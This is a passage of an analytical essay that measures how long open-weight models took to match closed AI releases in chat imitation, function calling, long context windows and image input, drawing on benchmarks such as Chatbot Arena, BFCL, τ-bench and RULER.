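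The drop from 17 to 10 probably overstates the damage. The test counts only exact matches with a short reference answer, and training on conversations may teach a model to phrase the same knowledge in a way that scores worse. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a tension between conversational training and the benchmarks. They also note that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions in pretraining, and that they tried only supervised imitation with simple ways of gathering data. But these caveats don't explain why raters judged the copies as good as ChatGPT on most prompts while the factual scores did not improve.

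In the right-hand column of the table, 6,000 examples of one narrow skill closed more than a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and more than half for the larger. Copying one narrow skill works much better than copying everything. A larger base model helped more than extra ChatGPT output did, and the study concludes that imitation is highly effective when the imitator already has a strong base model. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of V3 on reasoning from R1 fits that description.

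Later evidence supports this. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the open models of 2023 did well on chat evaluations but still lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. A score match for chat therefore needs at least one test of knowledge or skill in addition to any test of what people like.

### Matching GPT-3.5

The best-known test of which chat models people prefer is Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) published the first table in May 2023. Vicuna led with 1,169 points, ahead of OpenAssistant's 12-billion-weight model with 1,065 and Alpaca with 1,008. Vicuna's lead over OpenAssistant implies that it would win about 65% of their matchups. The comparison doesn't isolate the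 effect of using copied rather than volunteer-written data, since Vicuna also had the stronger base model, but it shows that voters didn't rate OpenAssistant higher for avoiding imitation.

The voters, however, were harder to impress than the paid raters. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude joined the leaderboard later in May, and Arena then reported a "substantial gap" between these three and all the open models. The difference may come from the questions. Arena's visitors ask whatever they want, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had removed coding prompts because ordinary raters couldn't judge them.

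ChatGPT has no Arena score from its launch, because voting began almost five months later. The nearest substitute is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The leaderboard also shows two automatic scores, which LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) explains. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4, and MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge. A copy of the leaderboard's data from February 2024, Hugging Face's *Update leaderboard_table_20240215.csv*, lists the March version at 7.94 on MT-Bench and 70.0% on MMLU. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French developer Mistral released with open weights on December 11, 2023, has 8.30 and 70.6%.

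Mixtral therefore matches the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on both tests, 376 days after ChatGPT, though its lead on MMLU is tiny. It would have failed on MT-Bench against the June version, which scored 8.39. Other open models came close sooner. A December 7 update to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) named Tulu-2-DPO-70B and Yi-34B-Chat as the best open models. Tulu missed the March version's MT-Bench score by 0.05, and Yi beat its MMLU score by 3.5 points. A rule that allowed a small shortfall, or used only one of the tests, would put the match at least four days earlier. SemiAnalysis instead pairs GPT-3.5 with Llama 2. The two automatic scores don't show when an open model first overtook GPT-3.5 in Chatbot Arena's votes.

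### Repeating the whole recipe

OpenAssistant passes the open-recipe test from the day of its release. Its 12-billion-parameter model starts from Pythia, a base model whose pretraining text is public, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry. The conversations and code are public too. But the recipe ends with supervised fine-tuning, so it omits the part of RLHF that was new.

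StableVicuna was tuned with human feedback, but it fails as an open reproduction for two reasons. Meta never disclosed what it trained LLaMA on, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, and LMSYS had no plan to release the conversations used to train Vicuna.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduces the reinforcement learning itself. It repeats a 2020 OpenAI project that used human feedback to train models to summarize text, using Pythia models of several sizes, and documents the implementation choices that made the reproduction succeed. It appeared in March 2024, about four years after the original. Following it produces a model that summarizes text rather than a chat model.

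*Tulu 3*, released in November 2024, included the data and tools for all of its post-training, along with reports of what hadn't worked. It aimed to close the gap between open and closed recipes, which earlier open recipes such as Tülu 2 had not done. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is private, so outsiders can reproduce the post-training but not the whole model. Olmo 3, from the same institute, publishes the pretraining data as well, and is probably the fullest open recipe for a capable chat model in 2026. Its nearest rivals are Apertus and SmolLM.

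The table gives the lag under each test, with extra rows where it matters whether the model was trained on human preferences or how good the recipe is. The first two figures are upper limits because Taori and colleagues already mention OpenChatKit and other open chat projects. The open-weight row uses OpenAssistant because Vicuna and StableVicuna need the original LLaMA weights, which Meta gave only to approved applicants. Counting the leaked copies as downloadable would reduce that lag to about 120 days, and the lag for a model trained on human preferences to 149 days.

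| Test | Release | Lag from ChatGPT | Lag from the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional version | Alpaca | At most 103 days (3.4 months) | At most 377 days |
| Open-weight version | OpenAssistant | At most 136 days (4.5 months) | At most 410 days |
| Open-weight version trained on human preferences | Llama 2-Chat | 230 days (7.6 months) | 474–504 days |
| Score match, on MT-Bench and MMLU | Mixtral 8x7B | 376 days (12.4 months) | 620–650 days |
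| Open recipe, supervised fine-tuning only | OpenAssistant | 136 days (4.5 months) | 380–410 days |
| Open recipe meant to rival closed post-training, base model excluded | Tülu 3 | 702–731 days (23–24 months) | 946–1,005 days |

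## Function calling: when open research came first

OpenAI had already published ChatGPT's training method, but function calling has a more mixed origin. Researchers at Meta and Berkeley described models that call outside software before OpenAI offered the feature to developers, so the lag is negative for part of this technique.

### One complete exchange

Function calling lets a model request something it can't do itself, such as looking up today's weather, which is one of the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A complete exchange takes four steps (the weather report here is made up):

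1. The developer's program sends the model a user's question about the weather in Boston, along with a description of a function called `get_current_weather`. The function takes a `location`, which is text, and a `unit`, which must be `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. The developer writes the description in JSON Schema, a standard notation for what a piece of structured data may contain.
2. The model puts out the function's name and the arguments `{"location": "Boston", "unit": "fahrenheit"}`.
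3. The program runs the function with those arguments and gets back `{"temperature": 61, "sky": "clear"}`. It adds this result to the model's input and starts the model again.
4. The model tells the user that it is 61 °F and clear in Boston.

Because the developer's program runs the function, it can ask the user before it sends an email or spends money. OpenAI recommended this from the start, partly because text returned by a tool can contain instructions that mislead the model.

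### Training a model to make calls

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognize when a request needs a function and to write JSON that fits the developer's description. OpenAI's announcement doesn't describe the training data. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of how a model can learn to use tools. The Meta project needed only a handful of human-written examples for each tool.

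The team prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, to insert possible calls into ordinary web text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. The rule for keeping a call was

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the model's prediction loss on the following words when it has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but no result. One of their example sentences says that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the loss there is 2.4 without the calculator's result and 0.9 with it. The difference of 1.5 exceeds a threshold of 1.0, so the call stays in. Only 994 examples with calculator calls survived at a threshold of 1.0, and 138 at 2.0. The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls. The fine-tuned model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger,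 at completing factual statements.

Constrained decoding can guarantee valid calls, which training only makes likely. Before the model picks each token, a program works out which tokens the schema still allows and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the model has just written `"unit":` and gives `celsius` a probability of 0.5, `fahrenheit` 0.3 and `kelvin` 0.2, the program removes `kelvin`, which the schema doesn't allow, and rescales the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. Schick and colleagues used the simplest form of this technique to switch tool use off, setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero.

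The guarantee covers only syntax, and only if the output isn't cut off. A model can still produce valid JSON that requests the weather for the wrong city. OpenAI relied on fine-tuning for its 2023 release and promised only that developers would get structured data "more reliably."

### What did OpenAI introduce?

OpenAI released function calling to developers on June 13, 2023. *Toolformer* had appeared in February, 105 to 132 days earlier. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented *Gorilla*, a Berkeley model, in May, 13 to 43 days before the release, and made its code, data and weights public.

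Neither Toolformer nor Gorilla does quite what OpenAI's feature does. Toolformer learned to use five tools, including a calculator and a Wikipedia search, and wrote its calls in brackets mid-sentence. A developer who wanted to add another tool would have had to retrain it. Gorilla comes closer because it can read a function's documentation at the time of the request. But it handles calls to machine-learning libraries, and its training data pairs every instruction with a call, so it had little chance to learn when not to make one.

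Gorilla's claim to beat GPT-4 also needs qualification. On calls to one library, Torch Hub, it got 59% right against GPT-4's 39%, and GPT-4 invented calls 37% of the time. Neither model had documentation in that test, but Gorilla had trained on the same catalog of functions, while GPT-4 had to rely on its general training. When both could retrieve documentation, Gorilla still led on two of the three libraries and tied on the third.

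The idea was older than all of these. Willison, in *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, called the release "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern," an earlier method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. OpenAI had already let ChatGPT call outside services through plugins, which Patil and colleagues mention in the Gorilla paper. If plugins count as the introduction, Gorilla came second and its lag is no longer negative.

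In June 2023, developers became able to describe a function the model had never seen and usually get back a usable call. That seems the best definition of the technique for measuring the lag, since it's what customers started paying for. OpenAI also supplied a format that others adopted. Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that by March 2024 the Gorilla team had a model called OpenFunctions that was trained to write OpenAI-style JSON. A shared format lets a developer swap one model for another without rewriting much of the program.

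### The open versions

| Release | Date | Days after OpenAI's release |
|---|---|---|
| Functionary, from the company MeetKai | Second half of 2023 | 18–201 |
| NexusRaven-V2, from the startup Nexusflow | December 5, 2023 | 175 |
| Gorilla OpenFunctions | By March 13, 2024 | At most 274 |
| Hermes 2 Pro, from the developer Nous Research | March 13, 2024 | 274 |
| Llama 3.1, from Meta | July 23, 2024 | 406 |

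The first four are mostly small models fine-tuned for function calling. With Llama 3.1, Meta built tool calling into a leading family of general-purpose models, so developers no longer needed a specialist model for it.

NexusRaven is the most interesting of these for timing because Nexusflow said it had overtaken GPT-4. The paper on the first version, *NexusRaven*, reports that it matched GPT-3.5 on functions it hadn't trained on. Unlike the makers of Gorilla, Nexusflow had avoided training on GPT-4's outputs, so this was more than distillation. Nexusflow also reported that the model succeeded 95% of the time with cybersecurity tools, against 64% for GPT-4, but a retrieval system gave NexusRaven worked examples, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

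The second version has a better claim. Nexusflow's *NexusRaven-13B* reports that this version beat GPT-4 by 7% and could handle nested calls, in which the result of one function becomes an argument of another. The company's press release, which AIwire printed as *Nexusflow Unveils NexusRaven-V2, Offering Advanced Software Tool Use Beyond GPT-4 Capabilities* (2023), says "up to" 7%, so the lead may have been smaller or absent in some cases. Analytics India Magazine's *NexusRaven Outperforms GPT-4 for Zero-shot Function Calling* reports that Nexusflow set up the benchmark itself.

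Open models looked weaker on the Berkeley leaderboard three months later. Willison found only one non-proprietary model in its top ten, OpenFunctions, whose makers run the leaderboard. NexusRaven-V2 may have matched GPT-4 on the calls Nexusflow chose, but that is weak evidence that open models in general had caught up by then.

### From one call to a whole task

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard began by scoring single calls. It turns each call into a syntax tree, with the function at the root and the arguments as branches, and compares this tree with the correct one. The Gorilla paper, which used an earlier form of the method, gives the example of a call that loads an image-recognition model. The function name, repository and model name have to match, but an optional setting does not have to. Stanford AIMS's *BFCL* explains that some questions have no suitable function, in which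 case the right response is to call nothing.

Scoring calls this way doesn't require running the functions, so the test can cover thousands of them. But comparing trees can't show whether a series of calls completed the task. According to Gorilla's changelog, version 2 (August 20, 2024) added functions and requests contributed by companies. Version 3 (September 21) added conversations with several steps and checked the state of the simulated service after the calls.

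Version 4 added web search and memory tasks. According to jonathanding's guide to the code, these count for 40% of the total score, multi-turn conversations for 30%, and everything else for 30%. A model that gets 90% on the older categories and 30% on the newer ones, including multi-turn conversations, would therefore score 48% overall, even though it is no worse at writing calls than before. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models excelled at single calls but still struggled with memory and long tasks.

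The τ-bench tests, from the customer-service company Sierra, go further in this direction by having a second model play a customer while the agent changes a booking or an order under company policy. On *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard at Princeton, closed models reached 56% and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 got 44%. The difference is six tasks out of 50, and *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of the 50, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The scores suggest a new gap, after open models had nearly closed the one on single calls, but its size is quite uncertain.

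*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor benchmark, gives the customer tools too, so the agent may need to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode on a simulated phone. Scores on these telecom tasks ranged from 34% for GPT-4.1 to 49% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models did about 20 percentage points better when they controlled all the tools themselves, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in guiding another person rather than in writing function calls.

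The newest version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), simulates a bank with 698 documents. The agent can discover some functions only by finding the documents that mention them. Tasks take 9.5 calls on average. GPT-5.2 did best, solving 25.5% of tasks on the first try. Even when given the right documents, no model exceeded 40%.

Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved only 9.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. If every task had the same 25.5% chance each time, that figure would be about 0.4%, so the model must have solved a few tasks fairly reliably and failed many almost every time. Later in the year, GPT-5.5 raised the first-try score to 37.4%.

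Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* has since ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Some of the rise since Sierra's update may come from differences in how the two organizations run the test. Grok and Muse Spark are closed, and Alibaba has usually kept its Max models closed too. If Qwen3.8 Max is an exception, an open-weight model leads by less than one task out of 97.

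A programming test gives a clearer comparison. In August 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, reported that Claude Opus 5 passed 58 of 63 runs and the open-weight Kimi K3 passed 57. An agent needs many tool calls for this work, but the scores also depend on programming skill, and both are close to the maximum, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 would do equally well on the banking tasks.

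### The lag under each test

These later benchmarks shouldn't change the lag for the feature OpenAI released in June 2023, because they test tasks it wasn't introduced for, such as running a bank's help desk. Using many tools over a long task and operating a screen are better treated as separate techniques, each with its own start date.

OpenAI published no function-calling score at the launch, so the match below is based on Nexusflow's later evaluation. Gorilla passes the functional test if calls to machine-learning libraries count as the same kind of task. Like Vicuna, it fails the open-weight test because it needs the original LLaMA weights. The table uses Olmo 3 Instruct, released on November 20, 2025, for the open recipe, but a smaller fully open model may have met the standard earlier.

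| Test | Release | Lag from June 13, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional version | Gorilla | −43 to −13 days |
| Open-weight version | NexusRaven-V2 | At most 175 days (5.8 months) |
| Score match, on single calls and the maker's own benchmark | NexusRaven-V2 | 175 days (5.8 months) |
| Open recipe | Olmo 3 Instruct | At most 891 days (29.3 months) |

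## Long context windows: advertised length against usable length

A context window is the most text a model can work with at once, including its own answer. Developers advertise it as a number of tokens. By advertised length, open developers reached both 100,000 and one million tokens soon after the closed companies. But many models that accept a long text can't use most of it. The lags grow to between ten months and a year and a half if a model also has to pass a test on what it has read.

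### Why length is a problem

A model's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. Extending the context from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens multiplies its length by 16 and the number of comparisons by 256.

The model also needs to know the order of the tokens. Many open models, including the Llama family, use rotary position embedding. Inside the attention mechanism, a list of d numbers represents each token. The method groups these numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

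angle of pair j = m × θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the result depends on how far apart the tokens are. In the smallest LLaMA model, d is 128. The fastest pair (j = 0) turns 57 degrees with every token, and the slowest (j = 63) needs about 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

Meta trained LLaMA on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, over which the slowest pair turns only 14 degrees. At 32,768 tokens it would turn 217 degrees, far outside the range covered in training. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a curve of comparison scores that stays between about −1 and 1 within the trained range but exceeds 8,000 outside it. A model trained on 2,048 tokens can fail to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the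 answer is only 100 tokens earlier, at position 2,900.

### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues, who worked at Meta, squeezed the long text into the range the model already knew. If L is the old maximum length and L′ the new one, the token at position m gets the position

m × L / L′

For an extension from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, this divides every position by 16. Token 32,000 gets position 2,000, and token 20,001 gets position 1,250.0625. Fractional positions work because a pair can rotate by any angle. The slowest pair again stays within 14 degrees.

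The model needs fine-tuning to adapt to the tighter spacing, but 1,000 steps were enough. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning raised the effective window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. A blogger called kaiokendev published the same idea at about the same time and used it to extend the context window from 2,000 tokens to 8,000.

Interpolation makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart because it slows all the pairs equally. The fastest pair now turns less than 4 degrees per token instead of 57. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) treats the pairs differently according to how many full turns each makes within the old window. Pairs that make more than 32 turns keep their speed, those that make less than one turn slow down by the full factor, and the rest slow down by an amount in between. YaRN also multiplies the comparison scores by a constant, about 1.6 for a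 16-fold extension. Peng and colleagues found that this improves predictions throughout the text.

Extending the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with YaRN took 384 chip-hours. A similar extension of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, to about 100,000 tokens took an estimated 6,400 chip-hours.

### Two steps at the frontier

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* announced on May 11, 2023, that Claude's context window had grown from 9,000 to 100,000 tokens and was available to customers through the API. Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a one-million-token window, in February 2024. The lags measured from Gemini 1.5 Pro allow for its introduction on any day of that month.

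| Open release | Date | Length | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B-StoryWriter | May 5, 2023 | 65,536 tokens in training, 84,000 in use | −6 days, if 84,000 is enough |
| Position interpolation | June 2023 | 32,768 | Too short for either step |
| Code Llama and YaRN | By September 2023 | About 100,000 and 128,000 | At most 142 days from Claude |
| Large World Model | February 2024 | 1 million | Within 28 days of Gemini, before or after |
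| Yi-34B-200K | By April 2024 | 200,000 | At most 355 days from Claude |
| Qwen2.5-1M | January 2025 | 1 million | 307–365 days from Gemini |
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Up to 4 million | 307–365 days from Gemini |

StoryWriter, from the startup MosaicML, used a different position method, ALiBi, which lets a model accept texts longer than those in its training data. Willison (2023), in *5th May 2023*, recorded that day that the weights of StoryWriter's base model were available and called StoryWriter's 65,000-token window "previously unheard of."

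StoryWriter beat Claude if the technique is defined as taking in a whole novel, but not if it is defined as handling 100,000 tokens. Anthropic and MosaicML both demonstrated their models on *The Great Gatsby*. Anthropic changed one line, and its Claude Instant model found the change in 22 seconds. MosaicML reports in *MPT-7B-StoryWriter-65k+* (2023) that it gave its model the full text and had it write an epilogue. Anthropic's demonstration shows that the model could find a particular line. The epilogue is weaker evidence, because a model could write a plausible one from the last few pages or from what it had already learned about a famous book.

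Large World Model, from Berkeley, is the other case where the timing is close. Hugging Face's *Large World Model* page shows that the million-token files were last updated on February 12, 2024, though they may have become public later. *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes Gemini 1.5 as concurrent work, so the two groups probably reached the same length independently. The Berkeley team started from Llama 2 and extended the window from 32,000 tokens to a million, doubling or quadrupling it at each stage. Their attention method splits a long text across many chips to get around the memory limit of a single chip.

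The finished model found one fact hidden in a million tokens almost every time, but it scored 69% when the text held four facts and the question asked for two of them.

### How RULER tests usable length

The standard check in 2023 was the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, built a harder test at Nvidia because models with nearly perfect needle scores could still fail at other uses of a long text. RULER has 13 tasks of four kinds:

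- Retrieval adds decoy needles, or asks for several needles at once.
- Tracing scatters statements such as "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" through the text and asks which variables have the value 12345.
- Aggregation asks for the most common words in a long list.
- Question answering hides the relevant paragraph among unrelated ones.

A program generates 500 examples of each task at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. A model's effective length is the longest of these lengths at which its average score exceeds 85.6%, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 4,000 tokens.

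| Model | Advertised length | Effective length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (closed) | 1 million | More than 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| GLM4, 9 billion weights | 1 million | 64,000 | 94.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2, 72 billion weights | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 53.7% |
| Yi-34B-200K | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
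| Llama 3 70B, extended by GradientAI | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| Large World Model | 1 million | Less than 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

The models in this table all date from 2024 or earlier, so the shortfalls are historical, but they were large. Yi advertised a 200,000-token context window, the same length that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) announced for Claude, but could use only about a sixth of it. Hsieh and colleagues found that in one of the word-counting tasks at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi's output was copied from the worked example at the top of the prompt. When they filled a 256,000-token text entirely with decoy needles, Yi's retrieval score dropped by about 40 points.

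Large World Model fails at 4,000 tokens because it is weak at any length, but it keeps 79% of its score up to 128,000 tokens. Qwen2 keeps only 55%, yet it gets an effective length of 32,000 because its score starts so much higher. Effective length therefore reflects both general ability and the ability to handle long text. That is probably the right measure for someone deciding whether to give a model a 100-page contract, but it is less suitable for judging whether the Berkeley team had solved the problem of length.

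RULER's tasks are also artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues say they could not verify that the scores predict performance on real documents. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark from Princeton, uses more realistic tasks. It finds that open models trail closed ones on tasks that require reasoning over the full text or following complex instructions, and that the gap widens with length. RULER may therefore make open models look better than they are.

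### The lags by usable length

RULER doesn't test any length between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so a model has to pass at 128,000 to show that it can use 100,000. None of the 15 open models that Hsieh and colleagues tested passed at that length, including Llama 3.1, which Meta released more than 14 months after Claude's longer window.

Jamba 1.5, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, did pass. It replaces most of the attention layers with a cheaper mechanism called Mamba, which reads the text in order and keeps a running summary. *Jamba* reports an effective length of 256,000 tokens for both sizes of the model. *HELMET* already listed Jamba 1.5 in October 2024, so the lag from Claude is at most 539 days, compared with 142 for advertised length. (AI21 ran this test itself. An independent run might move the score, but the larger model would have to lose more than nine points at 128,000 tokens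 to fail.)

This comparison holds the open models to a stricter standard than Claude, because RULER didn't exist in May 2023 and nobody knows whether the original 100,000-token Claude would have passed it. GPT-4 failed RULER at 128,000 tokens, where the small open model GLM4 scored two points higher.

For one million tokens, the best evidence is in *MiniMax-01* (2025), from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Its model keeps ordinary attention in only one layer out of eight and uses a linear version in the others, where the work grows in proportion to the length instead of its square. MiniMax extended RULER beyond 128,000 tokens:

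| Model | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, a later version | 91.7% | 91.6% | 86.1% | 85.0% |

Gemini falls just short of the 85.6% threshold for usable length at one million tokens, but the margin is too small to trust. At 128,000 tokens, Hsieh and colleagues scored Gemini 1.5 Pro at 94.4% and MiniMax scored it at 91.7%, so a change of version and test conditions can move the score by almost three points. MiniMax's six-point lead at one million tokens is more than such a change would explain, although MiniMax ran the test and chose which results to publish.

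Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1M appeared in the same month, and its usable length is less certain. The *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025) gives the 14-billion-parameter version a score of 92.2% on RULER at 128,000 tokens, the longest length it reports for that benchmark. At one million tokens, it reports only a test of finding a hidden number, on which that version got a perfect score.

The report also shows that usable length can depend on the software that runs the model, so two people who download the same weights may get quite different context windows. Full attention over a million tokens is slow, so engineers often compute only the comparisons between tokens that seem important. One existing shortcut of this kind could reduce the 7-billion-weight version's accuracy at finding a hidden sentence to 60% or lower beyond 400,000 tokens. Alibaba's engineers adjusted the shortcut and recovered most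 of the lost accuracy, and the model still read the input about four times as fast as with full attention. Memory is also an obstacle, because at one million tokens the temporary values in a single layer of this small model can take up 71 gigabytes unless the software processes the text in pieces.

### Open models in 2026

Million-token context windows are no longer unusual in open models. In June 2025, *MiniMax-M1* combined one with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek V4-Pro also offers one. But V4-Pro was less than half as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the million-token retrieval test that Mozilla reported. MiniMax-01 passed RULER at this length, but open models evidently still lag on harder tests.

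Scores at one million tokens are still scarce. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists only one model with a RULER score at that length, a base model called N-3-Super 120B-A12B, which is presumably Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super. It scores 88% at 128,000 tokens, 82% at 512,000 and 71% at one million, so by the 85.6% rule its usable length is between 128,000 and 512,000 tokens. Post-training might raise these scores, and a collected score is weaker evidence than a test of many models under the same conditions.

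Fiction.LiveBench tests something closer to what people do with long texts. The storytelling site fiction.live asks models questions about long stories. It runs all the tests itself and keeps the material private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. The benchmark's commonly used results are for about 120,000 tokens, so they can show whether open models can use the context length Claude introduced in 2023, but not whether they can use a million tokens.

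### The lag under each test

Anthropic's announcement included no benchmark score, so open models have none to match at 100,000 tokens. For one million tokens, the table uses MiniMax's comparison with the later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The open recipe is the least settled entry. Peng and colleagues published YaRN's code and tuned their models on a public collection of books, so outsiders can repeat the extension but not the training of Llama 2, the model it extends. Liu and colleagues list code and weights, but not training data, among their releases for Large World Model, which also starts from Llama 2. Olmo 3 is open from start to finish, but its context window stops at about 65,000 tokens.

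| Test | 100,000 tokens, from May 11, 2023 | One million tokens, from February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional version | −6 days (StoryWriter, at 84,000 tokens) | Within 28 days, before or after (Large World Model) |
| Open-weight version, advertised length | At most 142 days, or 4.7 months (Code Llama) | Within 28 days, before or after (Large World Model) |
| Open-weight version, usable length on RULER | At most 539 days, or 17.7 months (Jamba 1.5) | 307–365 days, or 10–12 months (MiniMax-01) |
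| Score match | No launch score to match | 307–365 days, or 10–12 months (MiniMax-01) |
| Open recipe | At most 142 days for the extension alone (YaRN) | No clear case |

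## Image and audio input: announcement against public access

OpenAI announced on March 14, 2023, that GPT-4 could answer questions about images, but it didn't begin the two-week rollout to ChatGPT subscribers until September 25, 195 days later. A month after the announcement, and five months before the rollout, other researchers had built open models that did the same kind of task.

### How a language model reads an image

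Developers add image input by converting the picture into lists of numbers like those that represent text tokens inside the model. These lists take up space in the context window alongside the text. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this for LLaVA, a model they built from two existing networks and one small new one.

One of the existing networks is a vision encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and had released for download in 2021. CLIP cuts a picture into small squares and puts out a list of numbers describing each. A picture 224 pixels wide and high gives 16 rows of 16 squares, or 256 lists of 1,024 numbers. The other is Vicuna, the chat model tuned on ChatGPT conversations. Its 13-billion-weight version works with lists of 5,120 numbers, so it can't use CLIP's output directly. A matrix W connects the two:

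H = W × Z

Here Z is CLIP's list for one square, and H is the list that Vicuna receives. W has 5,120 × 1,024 weights, or about 5.2 million, which is 0.04% as many as Vicuna has.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages, on eight Nvidia A100 chips:

1. They froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only W, on 595,000 pictures with captions. The model received a picture and a request to describe it briefly, and had to predict the caption. This taught W to produce lists that Vicuna could interpret.
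2. They kept CLIP frozen and trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of questions and instructions about pictures, with good answers.

Almost everything expensive already existed. As with Alpaca, the missing ingredient was training data, in this case for the second stage.

### Training data from a model that couldn't see the pictures

Outsiders could send GPT-4 only text in April 2023, so Liu and colleagues described pictures to it in words and numbers. They used COCO, a public collection of photos that people have captioned and marked with boxes around the objects. For a photo of travelers loading a car in a garage, GPT-4 received five captions, including "People try to fit all of their luggage in an SUV." It also received coordinates such as "person: [0.681, 0.242, 0.774, 0.694]," which put a person between 68% and 77% of the way across the photo and between 24% and 69% of the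 way down.

GPT-4 used this to write text as if it were looking at the photo. It produced 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that needed some reasoning, such as what difficulty the travelers face. People wrote only a few examples of each kind for it to follow.

LLaVA's method can't teach a model anything that the captions and bounding boxes leave out. If they didn't mention a license plate, GPT-4 couldn't write a reliable question about it. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argues that such data limits how much fine detail a model learns to notice. It replaced the text-only GPT-4 with GPT-4V, which reads images, once that became available. Both projects used distillation, but LLaVA could learn only from GPT-4's responses to text descriptions of scenes.

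Liu and colleagues report that LLaVA achieved 85.1% of GPT-4's score on a test they built. GPT-4 was given only text descriptions of the pictures, so the figure isn't a comparison of the two models' ability with images. GPT-4 also graded the answers. The team couldn't run GPT-4 on pictures, so to compare LLaVA with GPT-4's image input, they copied the examples printed in OpenAI's paper.

### A month behind or five months ahead

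OpenAI announced a single model that takes in a picture and follows free-form instructions about it. The technique needs that narrow a definition here because related systems already existed. Microsoft's Visual ChatGPT, published a few days before GPT-4, let people chat about pictures by passing text between ChatGPT and separate image models. Salesforce's BLIP-2, from January 2023, took in pictures directly, but Salesforce hadn't trained it to follow instructions about them. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, both built on Vicuna, fit the definition. Their papers appeared on April 17 and April 20.

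| Start date | Lag of LLaVA | Lag of MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, March 14, 2023 | 34 days | 37 days |
| Access through ChatGPT, September 25, 2023 | −161 days | −158 days |

The positive lags show how quickly outsiders could build something similar once they knew it was possible. The negative lags show how much earlier users could ask questions about a photo if they didn't mind who made the software. They could use an open model more than five months before ChatGPT offered the feature.

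As with the other techniques, the lag is measured from public access. That may have begun before September, since Microsoft started letting Bing users upload pictures to a GPT-4 chatbot on July 18, which would make LLaVA's lag −92 days. But a negative lag means less here than it did for function calling, where published research came first. When LLaVA appeared, OpenAI already had a working model and was holding back its image input. LLaVA also depended on GPT-4 for its training data, so open work came first only in that the public could use it first.

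### Flamingo: a published method without weights

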